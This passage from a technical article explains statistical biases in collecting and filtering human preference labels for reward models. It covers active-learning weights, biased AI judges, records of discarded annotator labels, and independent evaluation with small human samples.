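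*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reports the same problem in real survey data. The researchers used a model to decide whose answers to collect when estimating how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. When the model had little training data, asking the people it was unsure about gave a less precise estimate than asking people at random. The researchers therefore estimate the model's errors and use them to choose a mix of the two methods. In their experiments, the mix was essentially never worse than either method alone.

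They also use the model's predictions for the cases that nobody labels:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left( f_i + (Y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{q_i} \right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's prediction for case $i$, $Y_i$ is the human answer, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if someone labelled the case and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts "short" for every pair and 70% of people agree, $f_i$ is always 1 and the second term averages −0.30. The estimate then averages 0.70, despite the model's error.

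### When the bias from active learning helps

Weights of $1/q$ work when the developer decides on each case separately. Many active learners instead choose cases one at a time from a shrinking pool, which changes the probabilities at every step. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this situation. With $N$ cases in the pool and $M$ labels to collect, the weight of the $m$-th case is

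$$w = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{k} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $k$ is the case's chance of selection at that step divided by its chance under random selection. If the two chances are equal, the weight is 1. If the developer is choosing 100 cases from 1,000, the first one gets a weight of 0.28 at $k = 5$ and 4.6 at $k = 0.2$.

These weights removed the bias from estimates of a model's average loss. In linear regression, training with them also produced better models. But for small neural networks that classified images, the weights made little difference or slightly worsened the results.

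Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias that works in the opposite direction. Active learning selects unusually hard cases, so the loss on the labelled data is too high. A flexible network also overfits those data, which makes the loss too low. The two biases can partly cancel, so removing only the first can make the model worse. Farquhar and colleagues advise correcting the selection bias when evaluating a model, since overfitting is not an issue then.

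A developer could therefore train a reward model on unweighted labels but use weights to measure its accuracy. However, the networks in these experiments had only about 80,000 parameters, and the results were averages. A bias that improves the average could still harm a small group.

The evaluation advice has also worked for larger models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used the same weights to estimate the loss of language models with up to 70 billion parameters on text classification. With the same number of labels, the estimate's error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random selection.

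### Later work with preference data

Selection causes a further problem when an AI judge supplies some of the preference labels. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to travel questions by the same amount. These errors cancel in a balanced sample, but if a gate selects mostly coding questions, the reward model learns to favour length.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, build on Farquhar and colleagues' point about selection. They choose pairs that help separate human preferences from the judge's bias, rather than reweighting the labels. They tested this with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The regret column shows, in thousandths, how far the resulting policy was from one based on human preferences, so lower is better.

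| Selection rule | Regret | Accuracy at predicting human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 13.4 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.9 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.5 | 58.2% |
| Du and colleagues' method | 2.0 | 58.3% |

Selecting by entropy was clearly worse than selecting at random. The differences in accuracy were small, though, so the difference in regret may not matter much to users.

Another approach corrects the training loss. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) trains on many AI labels and uses a smaller set of human labels to estimate and remove the AI judge's bias. It also weights the human-labelled pairs to account for differences in how the responses were generated. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports results that match or exceed those from fully human-labelled data.

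Reweighting mainly addresses entrenched bias, by giving each kind of case its proper share of the data. It can't add cases that are missing from the pool or correct wrong labels. It also fails when a gate deletes labels because of their content. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) relies on the usual assumption that labels are missing at random, meaning that a label's absence doesn't depend on its content once we account for the recorded facts. A gate that deletes the 300 labels for the detailed answer breaks this assumption. All the remaining labels favour the short answer, so no set of weights can restore the split.

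### What a record of discarded labels should contain

To recover that split, developers need the deleted labels themselves. Storing them costs little, and a few extra fields make them far more useful.

| Field | What a developer could find out |
|---|---|
| Annotator, under a pseudonym | Whether the gate keeps removing the same people's labels |
| The annotator's reason | Whether the person wanted something different or misread the prompt |
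| The reason for removal | Whether the label failed a quality check or only contradicted a model |
| Model version | Whether a newer model would still reject the label |
| Score and threshold | How many labels a different threshold would restore |

In the earlier example of ten people with 100 labels each, a gate that discards the 300 dissenting labels removes every label from the three people who consistently prefer detail and none from the other seven. If the 300 labels were random mistakes, each person would lose about 30. An aggregated dataset would record "short preferred" in both cases.

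Developers can also have people check a random sample of the discarded labels. Berrada and colleagues did a small check of this kind after one of their tests failed, looking at film-review labels to which a language model had given a very low probability. Of the 45 labels with a probability below 0.7%, 75% were wrong, as were 67% of the 136 with a probability below 5%. Deleting all 136 would therefore have removed about 45 correct labels. These labels recorded whether a review was positive or negative, and the share of sincere labels could be higher for matters of taste.

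Keeping records of annotators carries a privacy risk. Liu, Shi and Sun list annotator metadata among the sensitive data in RLHF, but also call for better auditing of how models treat different groups. Pseudonyms are enough to check whether one person's labels are repeatedly discarded, but checking whether a gate discards more labels from some groups than others requires demographic data, such as PRISM's.

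Records of discarded labels mainly address the objection that gates hide minority judgments. They also support oversight by letting people review and reverse a gate's decisions. But they don't cover pairs that nobody labelled, so they can't show which pairs active learning skipped or where training used a pseudo-label instead of a human one.

### Independent judges and unfiltered people

After changing a gate, a developer still needs to check whether the trained model has improved. A judge model that shares the gate model's biases will reward the same mistakes, as can happen when related reward models both clean a dataset and score the result. In the 70/30 case, such a judge might pick the short answer 99% of the time. An independent judge should have a different base model and different training data, which should not include labels that the gate filtered.

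Even an independent judge doesn't fully substitute for human feedback. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices in 68% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. People would probably disagree with each other on some of the other 32%.

A small random sample of human labels can correct a judge's overall result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests methods that use human labels on 10% of comparisons to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction. If the judge picks the short answer in a share $J$ of all comparisons, in a share $a$ of those where people prefer it, and in a share $b$ of those where they don't, the true share is

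$$\theta = \frac{J-b}{a-b}$$

With $J = 0.90$, $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.69$, the corrected figure is 0.70. The closer $a$ and $b$ are, the more human labels the correction needs, because small errors in either have a larger effect on the result.

The correction also depends on who gave the human labels. If the developer has already excluded annotators who often disagree with the majority, the evaluation will miss the same preferences as the training data. The developer should therefore recruit at least some evaluators without filtering them by agreement with the majority or a model, but can still exclude people who fail attention checks. Reporting results by group also helps, as does choosing annotators for their knowledge of a topic when that knowledge matters.

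Independent evaluation can reveal all three kinds of harm, but only for the prompts and people it includes. It doesn't repair the training data, and if the evaluators can't judge an answer correctly, a better sample of them won't fix that.
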